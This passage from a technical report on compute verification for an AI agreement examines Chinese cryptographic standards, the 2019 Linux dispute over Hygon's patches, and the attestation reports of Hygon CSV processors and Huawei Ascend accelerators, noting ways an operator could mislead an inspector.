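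| Linear, Liu and Chen | $2^{126.5}$ | $2^{122}$ |
| Multidimensional linear, Liu and Chen | $2^{122.6}$ | $2^{122.7}$ |
| Linear, Liu | $2^{126.4}$ | $2^{121.7}$ |
| Multidimensional linear, Liu | $2^{122.3}$ | $2^{122.5}$ |

Liu's paper appeared in the journal of a regional university branch in Uzbekistan. Liu also claims an attack on 24 rounds but doesn't state how much computation it would need, so the claim deserves some caution. Even if the attack works, it falls eight rounds short of the full cipher.

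The differential attack needs the least data, $2^{118}$ blocks, or about five million billion zettabytes. The attacker encrypts pairs of blocks with a chosen difference and looks for output differences that occur more often than they would by chance. Li and Sun (2025) found that the 19-round pattern previously thought best for such attacks would make the attack slower than trying every key. They searched for better patterns and built an attack from one. Compared with existing 23-round attacks, it needs slightly more data but less time and memory, and is more likely to succeed.

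AES-128 is in a similar position. The best conventional attacks reach 7 of its 10 rounds, and a shortcut against all 10 is only about four times faster than trying every key. The fraction of rounds attacked is a rough basis for comparison because the two ciphers do different amounts of work per round. Still, the known attacks on both ciphers give no reason to think that anyone could read SM4-encrypted memory by breaking SM4.

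Much of this work is Chinese, but the literature that Liu reviews also includes attacks by Korean and European cryptographers, who have no obvious reason to protect SM4's reputation.

### Where the constants come from

Attacks on shortened versions are a poor way to find a trapdoor, a weakness that the designers planted and only they know how to use. A designer might hide one in the constants, so cryptographers prefer constants that come with an explanation. The starting values of SHA-256, for example, come from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers, which left its designers little room to choose.

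SM4's main constant is its substitution table. The regulator published it in 2006 without a design rationale, but outside cryptographers soon worked out the structure. The table treats each byte as an element of a finite field and computes its inverse, with a simple affine transformation before and after. AES builds its table in much the same way. The two are similar enough that *A Lightweight ISA Extension for AES and SM4* describes shared hardware for both ciphers, in which SM4 needs its own input layer of 27 logic gates and output layer of 38. Because the table has only 256 entries, anyone can exhaustively measure its resistance to differential and linear attacks. It matches the AES table on both, which leaves little room for an undiscovered weakness in the table.

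SM3's starting values have no published derivation. To exploit them, the designers would have had to find two messages that collide from some starting value and then make that value the standard. A collision in which the attacker picks one starting value for both messages is called a semi-free-start collision. Such attacks have reached 39 steps of SHA-256, which is similar to SM3. The designers would have needed one that covered all 64 steps of SM3, far beyond any published result. SM3 is also unusual in deriving its 64 step constants by rotating just two words. Researchers found that this creates a symmetry in a simplified version that uses XOR instead of addition, but they did not turn it into an attack on the real function.

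The SM2 curve is harder to clear. The standard describes an optional way to derive a curve from a seed so that others can check the derivation. Yet the regulator published the recommended curve without a seed or any other account of where $b$ came from. Outsiders can at least test it against every kind of weak curve in the open literature:

| Known weakness | How to recognise it | The SM2 curve |
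|---|---|---|
| The problem splits into small parts | The number of points has only small prime factors | The number of points, $n$, is itself prime |
| Anomalous curve, where the problem becomes easy | $n = p$ | $n$ and $p$ differ |
| Supersingular curve | $n = p + 1$ | $n$ is smaller than $p$ |
| The problem moves to an easier number system | $p^m - 1$ is divisible by $n$ for some small $m$ | No small $m$ works |

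The inspector can run all of these tests herself in moments on an ordinary computer. The SM2 curve could still belong to a class of weak curves that only Chinese cryptographers know about. Cryptographers have studied elliptic curves since 1985 without finding evidence of such a class, but no calculation can rule it out.

People have long had the same worry about the American curves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) generated P-256 by hashing a seed, and nobody has ever explained the seed. The hash stops a designer from starting with a bad curve and working backwards to a seed, but not from trying many seeds. If one curve in a trillion were secretly weak, an agency with enough computers could have found one after about a trillion tries. SM2's designers could have chosen any $b$, including one that gives a curve from a weak class too rare to find by searching. The hash is therefore weak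 evidence of an honest choice, which SM2's curve lacks. France's cybersecurity agency also published a national curve without an explanation.

Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, shows how a planted constant can weaken an algorithm. It has two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, and a secret state $s$. In each round it outputs most of the $x$-coordinate of $sQ$, and the $x$-coordinate of $sP$ becomes the next state. A designer who knows a number $h$ for which $P = hQ$ can try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover $sQ$. Multiplying by $h$ gives $hsQ = sP$, which reveals the next state and lets him predict all later output. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents had suggested that the NSA was behind the weakness.

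The same trick has no obvious use against SM2 signatures. They use one fixed point, $G$, and each chip's secret is its own random number $d$. Knowing how $G$ relates to another point doesn't help anyone find $d$ from $dG$.

How much a trapdoor in SM2 would matter to the inspector depends on who holds the signing keys. If a Chinese vendor holds them, the Chinese government may be able to get a false report by ordering the vendor to sign one, and a trapdoor would add little except a way to hide the forgery from the vendor's staff. If an agreement removed the keys from the vendor's control, a trapdoor could still let the government forge reports undetected.

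### The Linux dispute of 2019

These doubts came up in public when Hygon, a Chinese chipmaker, tried to add support for its encrypted virtual machines to Linux. Feng (2019), in *[PATCH 0/6] Add Hygon SEV support*, explained that Hygon's technology followed AMD's but used SM2, SM3 and SM4 in place of the usual algorithms. SM2's key exchange requires each side to send an extra random public key, so Hygon needed three new commands. Feng described SM2 as using "a special curve" and gave no evidence for the security of any of the algorithms.

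Paolo Bonzini, who maintains KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, was unimpressed. Bonzini (2019) told Hygon to convince the community that the algorithms were secure, because as far as he knew they could be "just as secure as double rot13". (Rot13 shifts each letter by 13 places, so applying it twice gives back the original text.)

Pascal van Leeuwen, an engineer at the Dutch office of the chip design company Inside Secure, defended the algorithms in the discussion of Feng's patches. He said that SM3 and SM4 were already in the Linux kernel, that cryptographers had analysed both and generally considered them secure, and that they were in heavy use in China. He also disclosed that his company sold hardware for SM3 and SM4 and had an interest in keeping them in the kernel.

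Bonzini accepted the correction about the kernel but not the argument from use. He wanted to be sure that the algorithms were not "another Speck or DUAL-EC-DRBG". Speck is a lightweight NSA cipher that Linux accepted in 2018 and removed later that year, after Google dropped its plan to use it. Nobody had broken the full cipher. Bonzini named the special curve and the unexplained starting values of SM3 as warning signs.

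Van Leeuwen replied that the specification was public, that anyone could leave SM2 out of their own kernel, and that the designers were innocent until proven guilty. He also argued that analysis had shown SM3 to be slightly stronger than SHA-2, though Bonzini had asked about its origin rather than its strength. Bonzini responded that a software project is not a court, and that whoever proposes unfamiliar cryptography has to show that it is secure. He gave the old encryption in PKZIP, a file compression program, as an example of something useful but insecure.

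Bonzini was right about who should carry the burden of proof, and an inspector could reasonably take the same position. Van Leeuwen was right about SM3 and SM4, which already had a good public record in 2019, but neither settled the question of the SM2 curve.

Feng replied for Hygon the next day that SM2 was an international standard as well as a Chinese one, and that this "should give us some confidence about its security". Tom Lendacky of AMD rejected all six patches for another reason. Hygon had added commands to AMD's interface without consulting the maintainers of its specification.

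### What ISO adoption adds

Feng's claim about SM2 was correct. SM2 signatures are in the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 14888-3, and SM3 is in the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 10118-3. A 2021 amendment added SM4 to ISO/IEC 18033-3. Before an algorithm becomes part of an ISO/IEC standard, experts from several countries have to read the specification and national bodies have to vote on it. Standardization also gives foreign cryptographers a stable English text and some reason to study it.

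Dual EC is a strong reason not to read more into ISO's adoption of the SM algorithms, because ISO also adopted that generator, the example Bonzini had in mind, in ISO/IEC 18031. ISO does sometimes reject algorithms. In 2018, delegates refused to add Speck to the standard for lightweight ciphers, partly because they distrusted its designer, the NSA. That distrust mattered more than any attack on the cipher, and ISO has no laboratory that could have settled whether Speck was secure.

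ISO's adoption of SM2 also largely leaves out the curve, because ISO/IEC 14888-3 deals with signing methods. SM2's equations work on any suitable curve, so the two governments could generate a new one together from public random numbers, using a procedure that neither side controlled, and keep the rest of SM2 unchanged. Existing chips and certificates use the recommended curve, so the change would need new certificates at least, and new chips wherever the curve is fixed in the circuits.

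### Errors in code and chips

Attacks on implementations have been much more successful than attacks on the algorithms. *MemJam* (2017) describes an attack on SM4 code in an Intel software library. Intel had protected the code by loading the whole substitution table into fast memory before use, so that an attacker could not learn anything from which parts were loaded. The attack uses finer timing differences, which it creates by running a program on the same processor core. The program repeatedly writes to addresses that the processor briefly confuses with the victim's, and this slows some of the victim's table lookups. The delays leak a few bits of a subkey at a time, starting from the last round, and four subkeys are enough to compute the main key. The paper calls SM4's design secure, and the faults were in Intel's code and processor.

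White-box implementations are meant to hide a key in software even from an attacker who controls the computer, as an operator inspecting his own server would. *Cryptanalysis of a Type of White-Box Implementations of the SM4 Block Cipher* (Lu and Li, 2021) describes a collision attack on one family of these implementations. An agreement should therefore keep SM4 keys in hardware.

SM2 code has had problems as well. In August 2021 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, fixed a bug that let an attacker overflow a buffer by sending malformed SM2-encrypted data. In September 2025 they disclosed that SM2 signing on 64-bit Arm processors took a variable amount of time, which might let a remote attacker recover the private key. This flaw would have put an attestation service on a Kunpeng server at risk if the service signed with an affected version of OpenSSL, but it would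 not have affected a TCM that signs inside its own chip.

The most delicate part of an SM2 signature is the random number $k$. Rearranging the signing equation gives

$$d = (k - s)(r + s)^{-1} \bmod n,$$

so anyone who learns one $k$ can compute the private key from the matching signature. Using the same $k$ for two different messages is just as bad. The two signatures give two equations with two unknowns, and solving them reveals $d$. ECDSA has the same weakness.

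A dishonest vendor could design a chip to generate $k$, the number that should be random in each SM2 signature, from a counter and a secret that the vendor also knows. Every $k$ would look random to the inspector, and every signature would pass. The vendor could then compute the $k$ behind a single signed report and recover the chip's private key, even if the chip had generated that key itself and never exported it. This attack requires no weakness in SM2, so cryptanalysis of the algorithm would not uncover it. The inspector would have to examine the chip's random number generator, or insist on a signing method that derives $k$ from the message and the private key in a fixed way. With such a method, reviewers could load a test key into a sample chip and compare its signatures with the ones they calculate, although a chip designed to detect the test could still behave differently in the field.

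### Quantum computers and China's next algorithms

A large quantum computer would break SM2. Shor's 1994 algorithm solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently, on the SM2 curve just as on P-256. In 2017 Microsoft researchers estimated that breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 2,330 error-corrected qubits, each made from many physical qubits. SM3 and SM4 would be weakened less. Grover's algorithm cuts a search through $2^{128}$ SM4 keys to about $2^{64}$ steps, but those steps have to run largely one after another, so the attack would gain much less in practice.

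For attestation, the main danger is that signatures could be forged once a quantum computer can break SM2. Reports that the inspector had stored before then would remain good evidence, because she knows when she received them. A report that an operator produced afterward would be worthless, even if the operator claimed the chip had signed it years before. Encrypted data is exposed sooner, since an adversary can record an SM2 key exchange today and decrypt it when such a computer exists.

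China has been looking for replacements. The Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research ran a competition for new designs and announced the winners in January 2020. The top prizes went to schemes based on lattices, which also underlie most of the post-quantum standards that NIST published in August 2024. In February 2025 China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards opened a programme inviting proposals from around the world for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers, which could lead to successors for SM3 and SM4 as well as SM2.

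China could use the programme to answer Bonzini's question in advance, by publishing how every constant was derived and why each design choice was made. The timing is awkward for an agreement on AI, because a server bought now may have an SM2 secure boot key fixed in its silicon. Software updates can change how the server signs reports, but they can't replace that key, so the change to a new algorithm may have to wait for new hardware.

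## How does Hygon's CSV protect and attest a virtual machine?

Hygon, the company behind the disputed Linux patches, makes server processors that run the same x86 software as Intel's and AMD's, and it built its first ones under a licence from AMD. China Secure Virtualization (CSV) is its technology for confidential virtual machines. A CSV report covers one virtual machine, called the guest, whereas a TCM or TPCM reports on the whole server. The host is the rest of the server, including the operating system that starts the guest. The operator would control the host during an inspection, so CSV would have to protect the guest from the operator.

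The secure processor, a small separate processor inside the main chip, handles most of the protection and attestation. It holds the keys and runs Hygon's security firmware. The host can send it commands, such as a request to start a guest, but Hygon designed it so that the host never sees a guest's key.

### Three generations of protection

The first generation, plain CSV, encrypts each guest's memory with SM4, using a different key for each. Data is unencrypted inside the chip, so the processor has to keep guests apart there too. According to OpenAnolis, a Chinese Linux community whose founding council included Alibaba Cloud, Arm and Intel, Hygon's processors give each guest an identification number and separate cache resources.

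When a guest pauses, the processor saves its registers to memory so that the host can use the processor. CSV did not encrypt these saved registers, which may hold part of a password or an encryption key. CSV2 encrypts them as well.

Even a host that can't read the guest's memory may be able to tamper with it. Suppose the guest keeps a count of training steps for the inspector. On Monday the operator copies the encrypted page that holds the count, and on Friday he writes the old copy back to the same address. The page decrypts correctly because the key and address haven't changed, and the guest continues counting from Monday's number. The host could also swap two pages by editing the nested page table, which translates the guest's memory addresses into physical ones.

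CSV3 is meant to stop both tricks. *CSV3 patch series part 1*, by Hygon engineer hanliyang, describes isolation hardware that only the secure processor can configure. This hardware blocks any outside read or write of the guest's private memory. The secure processor also takes over the nested page table for that memory, so the host can't rearrange the pages.

| Hygon | Processor | What it adds | Nearest AMD technology |
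|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | Hygon 2 | Memory encryption | SEV |
| CSV2 | Hygon 3 | Encryption of saved processor state | SEV-ES |
| CSV3 | Hygon 5 | Isolation of private memory from the host | SEV-SNP |

*1st patchset for CSV3*, by the Hygon developer wojiaohanliyang (2024), is the source for the processors and the first two matches. It describes the CSV and CSV2 interfaces as compatible with AMD's. Feng could therefore reuse most of AMD's Linux code when he added the Chinese algorithms, and he tested his patches on both an AMD and a Hygon processor.

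The developer names no AMD equivalent for CSV3. SEV-SNP is the nearest in purpose, since AMD introduced it to stop a malicious host from replaying or remapping memory. SEV-SNP leaves the nested page table with the host and adds a second table, the reverse map table, that records who owns each page of physical memory. The processor checks this second table before it allows a write. The host can usually still read the encrypted bytes, and AMD lists "ciphertext hiding" as a new feature of a later processor generation. CSV3 blocks the host's reads from the start. It also takes the nested page table out of the host's control, much like Intel's TDX, in which an Intel software module controls the equivalent table.

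### From launch to a shared page

The patches that Hygon engineers contributed to openEuler show how a CSV3 guest starts and runs:

1. While the host is booting, its Linux kernel sets aside large contiguous blocks of memory for CSV3 guests. The administrator chooses how much, up to 80 per cent of the total, and the default is none. The kernel then gives the secure processor a list of these regions.
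2. To create a guest, the host takes memory from the regions and hands it to the secure processor, which enters it in the guest's nested page table.
3. The host supplies the guest's first code, usually its firmware. The secure processor encrypts this code and the starting state of the guest's virtual processors, and it records a hash called the launch digest.
4. The guest's owner can send a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, for the secure processor to place in the guest's memory.
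5. The guest starts. Its kernel finds out that CSV3 is active and prepares a channel for "secure calls", which are requests from the guest to the secure processor.

The launch digest covers only what the host loaded in the third step. If that was just the firmware, two guests with different operating systems could have the same digest. An openEuler patch from hanliyang, in *Support kernel boot verification and secret injection for Hygon CSV3 VM*, lets the host load data in several pieces, which CSV3 needs to check the guest's kernel at boot. An inspector would have to know whether a guest used this feature to know what its digest covered.

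A guest that kept all its memory private could not communicate, because network cards and disks belong to the host. To send the inspector a training log, for example, the guest picks a page and removes that page's encryption mark from its page table. It then makes a secure call to have the secure processor record the page as shared, as hanliyang explains in *CSV3 patch series part 2*. The guest copies the log into the page, and the host's network driver reads it from there. To make the page private again, the guest restores the mark and makes another call. In the guest's kernel, Hygon's call comes just before the step where an AMD guest would update the reverse map table.

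The operator can read and change anything in a shared page, so the guest has to encrypt and sign the log before copying it there. CSV3 also can't force the operator to deliver the log or to keep the guest running.

### One attestation, step by step

Hygon publishes the code for requesting and reading reports as an open-source library, *csv-rs 0.1.0*, on Docs.rs. The inspector could study it or write her own version from the same formats, so she wouldn't have to run Hygon's software to check its signatures.

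The request has a 64-byte field for data the requester chooses. She could use the first half for her nonce, and the guest could fill the second half with the SM3 hash of a public key it has just generated. The hash lets her require that all later messages come from whoever holds the matching private key. Otherwise, the operator could pass her nonce to an honest guest, send back that guest's report and then connect her to a different machine.

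A 16-byte field holds another nonce, which the library calls `mnonce`. If the caller doesn't supply one, the library generates it inside the guest. An `mnonce` that the inspector didn't choose therefore gives her no evidence that the report is new.

The guest's kernel passes the request to the secure processor, which fills in the report and signs it with SM2. The signed fields include the inspector's data, the launch digest and the policy, which is a set of rules that the secure processor enforces on the host. Other signed fields identify the guest and the key its owner used to communicate with the secure processor during launch. If the two governments made the inspector the guest's owner, she could check that this key was hers.

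Four Hygon keys link the report to the company. The Hygon root key (HRK) signs a certificate for the Hygon signing key (HSK), which signs one for the chip endorsement key (CEK) in each processor. The CEK signs a certificate for the platform endorsement key (PEK), and the PEK signs the report. The inspector's checks run as follows:

| Item | What the inspector checks | What she must take from Hygon |
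|---|---|---|
| HRK | The certificate matches a copy she obtained earlier, and its self-signature is valid | Nobody outside Hygon can use the private key |
| HSK | The HRK signed its certificate | Hygon uses the HSK only for keys inside real chips |
| CEK | The HSK signed its certificate | The private key exists only in that one chip |
| PEK | The CEK signed its certificate | The private key never leaves the secure processor |
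| Report | The PEK signed the fields | The firmware filled them in truthfully |
| Requester's data | Her nonce and the hash of the guest's public key are there | Nothing further |
| Launch digest | It equals her reference value | The firmware hashed everything it loaded |
| Policy | It equals the value the two sides agreed | The firmware enforces it |

Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* has a built-in copy of the HRK certificate, taken from Hygon's website. The inspector would do better to get a copy when the agreement is signed and compare the two, because the HRK's signature on its own certificate shows only that whoever made the certificate had the matching private key. The PEK certificate arrives with the report. For the HSK and CEK certificates, Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/csv/cert/mod.rs* contacts a Hygon server and sends it the chip's serial number. If the inspector requested them during an inspection,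 Hygon would learn which machine she was examining and could warn the operator or fail to answer. She could avoid that by collecting the certificates for all declared chips in advance.

The PEK certificate and the serial number are outside the report's SM2 signature. The secure processor protects them with a keyed hash, but the key is the `mnonce`, which anyone with the report can read. An operator could replace either item and compute a new hash, but this wouldn't help much. The report's signature would fail to verify with another chip's PEK certificate, and a false serial number would lead to a CEK that hadn't signed the PEK.

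The certificate format allows two signatures, and Docs.rs lists an "Owner Certificate Authority" among the key types. In AMD's original scheme, which Hygon followed, the owner's signature lets a company mark a server as its own. The inspector has to check for the CEK's signature, because the operator could have made the owner's.

The verifier would also need a way to find out when keys have been stolen. Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/ca/chain.rs* checks the HRK's signature on itself and on the HSK, but does not check either key against a list of revoked keys. An agreement should require Hygon to publish such a list and set a deadline for adding compromised keys.

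### Why the firmware build matters

Hygon has two versions of the report, and the older one leaves out something important.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | CSV, CSV2 and CSV3 | CSV3 with firmware build 2337 or later |
| Launch digest and policy | Signed | Signed |
| Firmware build number | Absent | Signed |
| Runtime measurement registers | Absent | Five, all signed |
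| Masking of fields | A 4-byte number outside the signature | None |

Suppose build 2400 of Hygon's firmware had a bug that let the host read a guest's memory, and build 2401 fixed it. A cheating operator could keep running build 2400. Hygon's signature on it would still be valid, so secure boot would accept it unless the chip blocked old versions. For the same guest and request, the two builds would produce version 1 reports that differed only in their random values and signatures. A version 2 report includes the build number, so the inspector could see that it was 2400 and reject the report.

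In version 1, she can also get partial information about the firmware from the policy, which can set a minimum version for the firmware's interface, and from the PEK certificate, which has a field for a firmware version. But one interface version can cover many builds, and a certificate can only describe the firmware in use when the certificate was created.

The firmware supplies the build number, so an attacker who used a bug in build 2400 to take control of the secure processor could make it sign a report that gave the number as 2401. AMD makes this harder in SEV-SNP. Chip Security Notes' *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* describes a chain made up of a root key, a signing key and a versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), which signs the report. The chip derives the VCEK partly from its firmware versions, so breaking old firmware doesn't reveal the key for newer firmware. Hygon's report format has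 no such link between the signing key and the build.

The masking in version 1 is a separate weakness. The firmware XORs every field with a random 4-byte number and includes that number in the report so that the verifier can unmask the fields. The signature covers the masked fields but not the number, so an operator could change the number, and with it the apparent value of every field, without invalidating the signature.

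For example, he could run a guest that permits debugging and then flip the lowest bit of the number, so that debugging appears forbidden. The flip would also change the inspector's nonce, but he could offset that by requesting the report with a nonce altered in the opposite way. However, the flip would change the launch digest too, and he has no practical way to find a program whose digest becomes the approved one after the flip. The inspector is therefore safe if she compares the whole digest, but could be fooled if she checks only the nonce and the policy.

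Version 2 also includes measurements made after launch. According to yangge's *Add coco measurement capabilities for the CSV3 virtual machine* (2025), the secure processor maintains five runtime measurement registers. The first always equals the launch digest. Software in the guest can extend the other four, much as a server extends the registers of a TPM or TCM. In July 2025, wojiaohanliyang proposed Linux support for the registers and wrote that they would help a verifier judge whether a guest was behaving as expected.

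Suppose both governments approve a guest image that hashes every program into a register before running it. If the operator starts this image and later runs a second training program, the launch digest stays the same, but the register changes, and the guest's log should contain an entry for the new program. If the log omits it, replaying the log gives a value that doesn't match the register. This check depends on the approved image because the secure processor doesn't monitor the guest's programs. If the image let an administrator run a program without hashing it, the register wouldn't change.

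An inspector could receive the weaker report without asking for it. When a program requests version 2 on a machine that doesn't support it, the function in Hygon's *csv_rs/api/guest/mod.rs* returns version 1 instead of an error. An inspection agreement should therefore require version 2 by name, and the inspector's software should reject anything else. This would rule out every server with only CSV or CSV2, whatever firmware it runs.

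### The debug bit

The policy is a 32-bit number that the guest's owner sets at launch, and nobody can change it while the guest exists. The secure processor blocks the host from debugging the guest if the policy's lowest bit, called NODBG, is 1, and allows it if the bit is 0.

Debugging gives the host a way around the encryption. The openEuler patches define two CSV3 debug commands, one that reads a guest's memory and one that reads its saved processor state. CSV and CSV2 are compatible with AMD's original interface, which also has a debug command that writes to encrypted memory. On those older machines, an operator could start the approved program, let the secure processor record its launch digest, and then rewrite the program in memory. The attestation report would still contain the approved digest and a valid signature.

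Developers need debugging to find faults in their own software, so a report from a guest that permits it is not evidence of an attack, but the report is useless for an inspection. The signature covers the policy in both versions, but a valid signature doesn't mean that the bit is 1, so the inspector has to check the bit as well.

She should also check the neighbouring bits. One forbids the guest from sharing its key with other guests, and another forbids the host from moving it to a different machine. A policy of all zeros permits debugging, sharing and moving. Hygon kept AMD's layout for these rules and added its own in some of the bits AMD had left empty, including minimum versions of the HSK and CEK for any machine that receives the guest. It would be simplest for the agreement to fix the whole 32-bit number, so that her software could reject any other value.

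### The accelerator's separate report

CSV protects a virtual machine that runs on the main processor, but AI training mostly takes place on accelerators. Hygon's accelerator is the DCU, which does a similar job to a GPU, and the company has given it an attestation report of its own. The body of the report in Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* has these fields:

| Field | Size |
|---|---|
| Version of the format | 4 bytes |
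| Chip identity | 16 bytes |
| User data | 64 bytes |
| Measurement | 32 bytes |
| Reserved | 128 bytes |
| Purpose and algorithm of the signature | 8 bytes |

The DCU's certificate chain is shorter than a CSV guest's because it has no PEK. The HRK signs the HSK, the HSK signs the DCU's CEK, and the CEK signs the report. The verification function in Hygon's *csv_rs/api/dcu/mod.rs* first compares the report's user data, where the inspector's nonce would go, with the value that the verifier expects. It then checks the HRK's self-signature and the three signatures below it, but it doesn't compare the measurement with a reference value. The inspector would need a list of approved values from Hygon. Hygon would also have to explain what the chip measures, because the code describes the field only as "measurement data". It is probably the chip's own firmware.

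The report would be most useful for counting. If 500 DCUs return valid reports with different chip identities, the inspector has good evidence of 500 separate accelerators, provided that Hygon has issued only one certificate for each. The reports can't show that there isn't a 501st, because the library gets its list of DCUs from Linux, which the operator controls. The library returns an error if a request to a listed DCU fails or if it gets no reports at all, but it can't detect a DCU that Linux leaves off the list, and the verification function checks only the reports it receives. The inspector would have to compare the results with an inventory from a physical inspection.

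The report contains almost nothing about the chip's work. It has no named field for the program, the model, the time spent or the number of calculations. If a data centre with 1,000 DCUs ran a chatbot in March and trained a banned model in April on the same firmware, the reports from the two months could differ only in the nonces and signatures. An agreement that capped the computation in a training run would need a record from another source, such as approved software that logs each job inside a CSV guest.

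To use such a log, the inspector would have to know that the guest was controlling the DCUs. Neither report has a field that identifies the other device. She could partly connect them by having the guest collect the DCU reports, hash them with her nonce, and put the hash in its own request to the secure processor. This would show that the approved guest had obtained those reports. But the guest could have received them over a network from DCUs in another room, and the operator could be using the same DCUs for a second job.

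AMD's Trusted I/O, listed for its EPYC 9005 processors, is meant to address this problem. It extends a confidential virtual machine to accelerators and other devices by letting them prove their identity and configuration to the guest, and it keeps the host's drivers from interfering with the guest's work on the device. Hygon would need something similar before an inspector could treat a guest and its DCUs as one protected system. A smaller improvement would be a signed counter of the calculations each DCU has performed. The counter would fit in the 128 reserved bytes, which the signature already covers, but the inspector would still have to trust Hygon's firmware to count correctly.

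### Where CSV is in use

Chinese Linux distributions have supported CSV for several years. In December 2021, a developer asked for CSV attestation in OpenAnolis's kernel (福兵, 2021, *支持Hygon CSV vm attestation功能*), and the project had marked the request as fixed by March 2022. OpenAnolis's white paper on confidential computing lists support for CSV and CSV2 in its Anolis 8 system. It also attributes part of the demand to Chinese policies on domestic technology and data security, which call for a root of trust under Chinese control.

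CSV3 came later, and in December 2024 *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest* (wojiaohanliyang, 2024) reported that a newer OpenAnolis kernel could not yet request a CSV3 report. openEuler has since accepted hanliyang's patch for this, *Support CSV3 Attestation*. The proposal to add the runtime registers followed in July 2025, so a server with a CSV3 processor may lack the software to use a version 2 report.

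At least one system built on CSV is in commercial use. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a service that combines CSV reports with reports from a TPM, so customers don't depend on the processor's maker alone. Its developers have deployed a first version on Hygon machines, where it supports "real-world applications", and are extending it to AMD and Intel. CNCF doesn't name the customers or their countries.

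Software from outside China can check Hygon's reports too. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* lists CSV among the technologies whose evidence Trustee, an open-source verifier, can validate. But the Confidential Containers project, which develops Trustee, leaves CSV out of its list of platforms on which its software can run workloads directly on a server. That list includes Intel, AMD and IBM technologies. For such servers, the manual for Red Hat's commercial edition, *Chapter 3. Configure*, names only Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Engineers with AMD and Intel email addresses reviewed one of Hygon's CSV3 patches for openEuler, but that patch changed the Linux kernel, not the firmware inside the secure processor.

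None of this amounts to a foreign organisation relying on CSV. A bank or government outside China would be relying on it if it sent its own secrets to a Hygon server because it trusted Hygon's signature as proof that they would be safe.

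## What can Huawei's Ascend accelerators prove about themselves?

Huawei's Ascend chips are neural processing units (NPUs), accelerators for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most AI training. A Chinese data centre that trained a large model on domestic hardware would probably use them alongside Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Huawei advertises an attestation report for Ascend but gives few details of its contents. Researchers at the company's Zurich laboratory have explained step by step how their prototype checks an AI program before the chip runs it. The prototype needed altered firmware, so it doesn't show what a chip bought from Huawei can do.

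### Security features in the product

Huawei (2025) describes the features in a white paper on computing infrastructure. Ascend NPUs have a built-in hardware root of trust, and so do the BMC chips. Both support secure boot and DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an industry method that ties a chip's identity to its firmware. In DICE, the hardware holds a secret $U$ that only the earliest boot code can use. Each time the chip starts, it combines the secret with a hash of the firmware it is about to load:

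$$C = \mathrm{HMAC}(U, H(\text{firmware}))$$

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. The chip derives its later keys from $C$, so changing the firmware changes those keys, and they no longer match the certificate for the approved firmware. If one of these keys signed Ascend's reports, they would avoid a weakness in Hygon's reports, whose signing key doesn't depend on the firmware build. Huawei doesn't specify which key signs Ascend's reports.

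Huawei says the boot firmware, the firmware of the security module that holds the keys, and the BMC's management software have passed Common Criteria evaluation at "EAL4/5+". Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a licensed laboratory tests a product against a written set of security claims, at one of seven levels. Each certificate applies to a particular version, so the inspector would have to find the certificate and check that its version matches the one on the machine. The white paper gives no certificate or version numbers.

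For confidential computing, Huawei offers NPU TEE, a trusted execution environment inside the accelerator. It treats the host's operating system, drivers and AI software as untrusted. Its TEE extension stops them from reading the model's weights, the user's data and the intermediate results in the NPU's memory. When one user's job ends, the NPU clears that memory before starting another user's job. Huawei describes this protection as isolation and does not claim that the NPU encrypts its memory.

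The NPU also produces a measurement report containing its identity and "security status". To use it, the inspector would need the exact fields, the certificate chain, the signature algorithm and a source of reference hashes. The white paper gives none of these, whereas Hygon has published code that parses its reports field by field. Ascend servers work with standard TPMs, which could at least give her a report about the server in a known format.

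She would also struggle to tell which chips have which features. The white paper contains no Ascend model numbers, so it doesn't establish whether NPU TEE works on a 910A or on the later 910B and 910C. It also warns that a customer's contract may not include every feature.

| Feature | Hardware that Huawei names |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and DICE | Ascend NPUs and BMC chips, no models given |
| NPU measurement and remote attestation | Ascend, no models given |
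| NPU TEE | Ascend NPUs, no models given |
| Strict limits on what cluster management software can reach | "Next-generation Ascend platform" |
| Confidential virtual machines built on TrustZone | Kunpeng, using a feature of Armv8.4 and later |
| Confidential virtual machines with Arm's newer hardware support | Future Kunpeng processors |
| Confidential computing across a large cluster | Planned |

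Another feature, PMCC, scrambles a model's weights so that they work only on a particular NPU, and it can also scramble users' data. Huawei reports a slowdown of under 1 per cent when only the data is scrambled and around 5 per cent when the weights are too. Scrambling protects a company's model from theft, but it would mostly hinder an inspector, who could learn less from any weights she was allowed to examine.

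### The link to Kunpeng

An NPU does the arithmetic, but a program on the server's main processor controls what it computes and supplies the data. Evidence about a training run therefore has to cover both chips.

Kunpeng processors use TrustZone, an Arm technology that divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world. Software in the normal world, including the host's operating system, cannot access the secure world's memory. Huawei's virtCCA puts whole confidential virtual machines in the secure world, where a small program called the TMM manages their memory and generates the evidence for their attestation reports.

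virtCCA is named after Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a newer design in which confidential virtual machines run in a separate world with encrypted memory. When Huawei published its white paper, Arm servers on the market lacked full hardware support for CCA, so virtCCA uses TrustZone to offer the same interfaces on existing chips. TrustZone restricts which software can reach an address but doesn't itself encrypt the contents of memory. A verifier should therefore check whether a Kunpeng report comes from virtCCA or from true CCA hardware, even if both machines run identical programs.

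Huawei's CoDA system connects accelerators to these virtual machines. Hardware in the Kunpeng chip controls traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards, and lets only the confidential virtual machine use the assigned device. The device needs no security features of its own, which makes CoDA easy to install on existing servers. In Huawei's tests with solid-state drives, it was as fast as an ordinary virtual machine. But because the device never has to authenticate itself, an operator might plug in an Ascend card with old firmware, or another device that imitates one, and the Kunpeng report could look the same.

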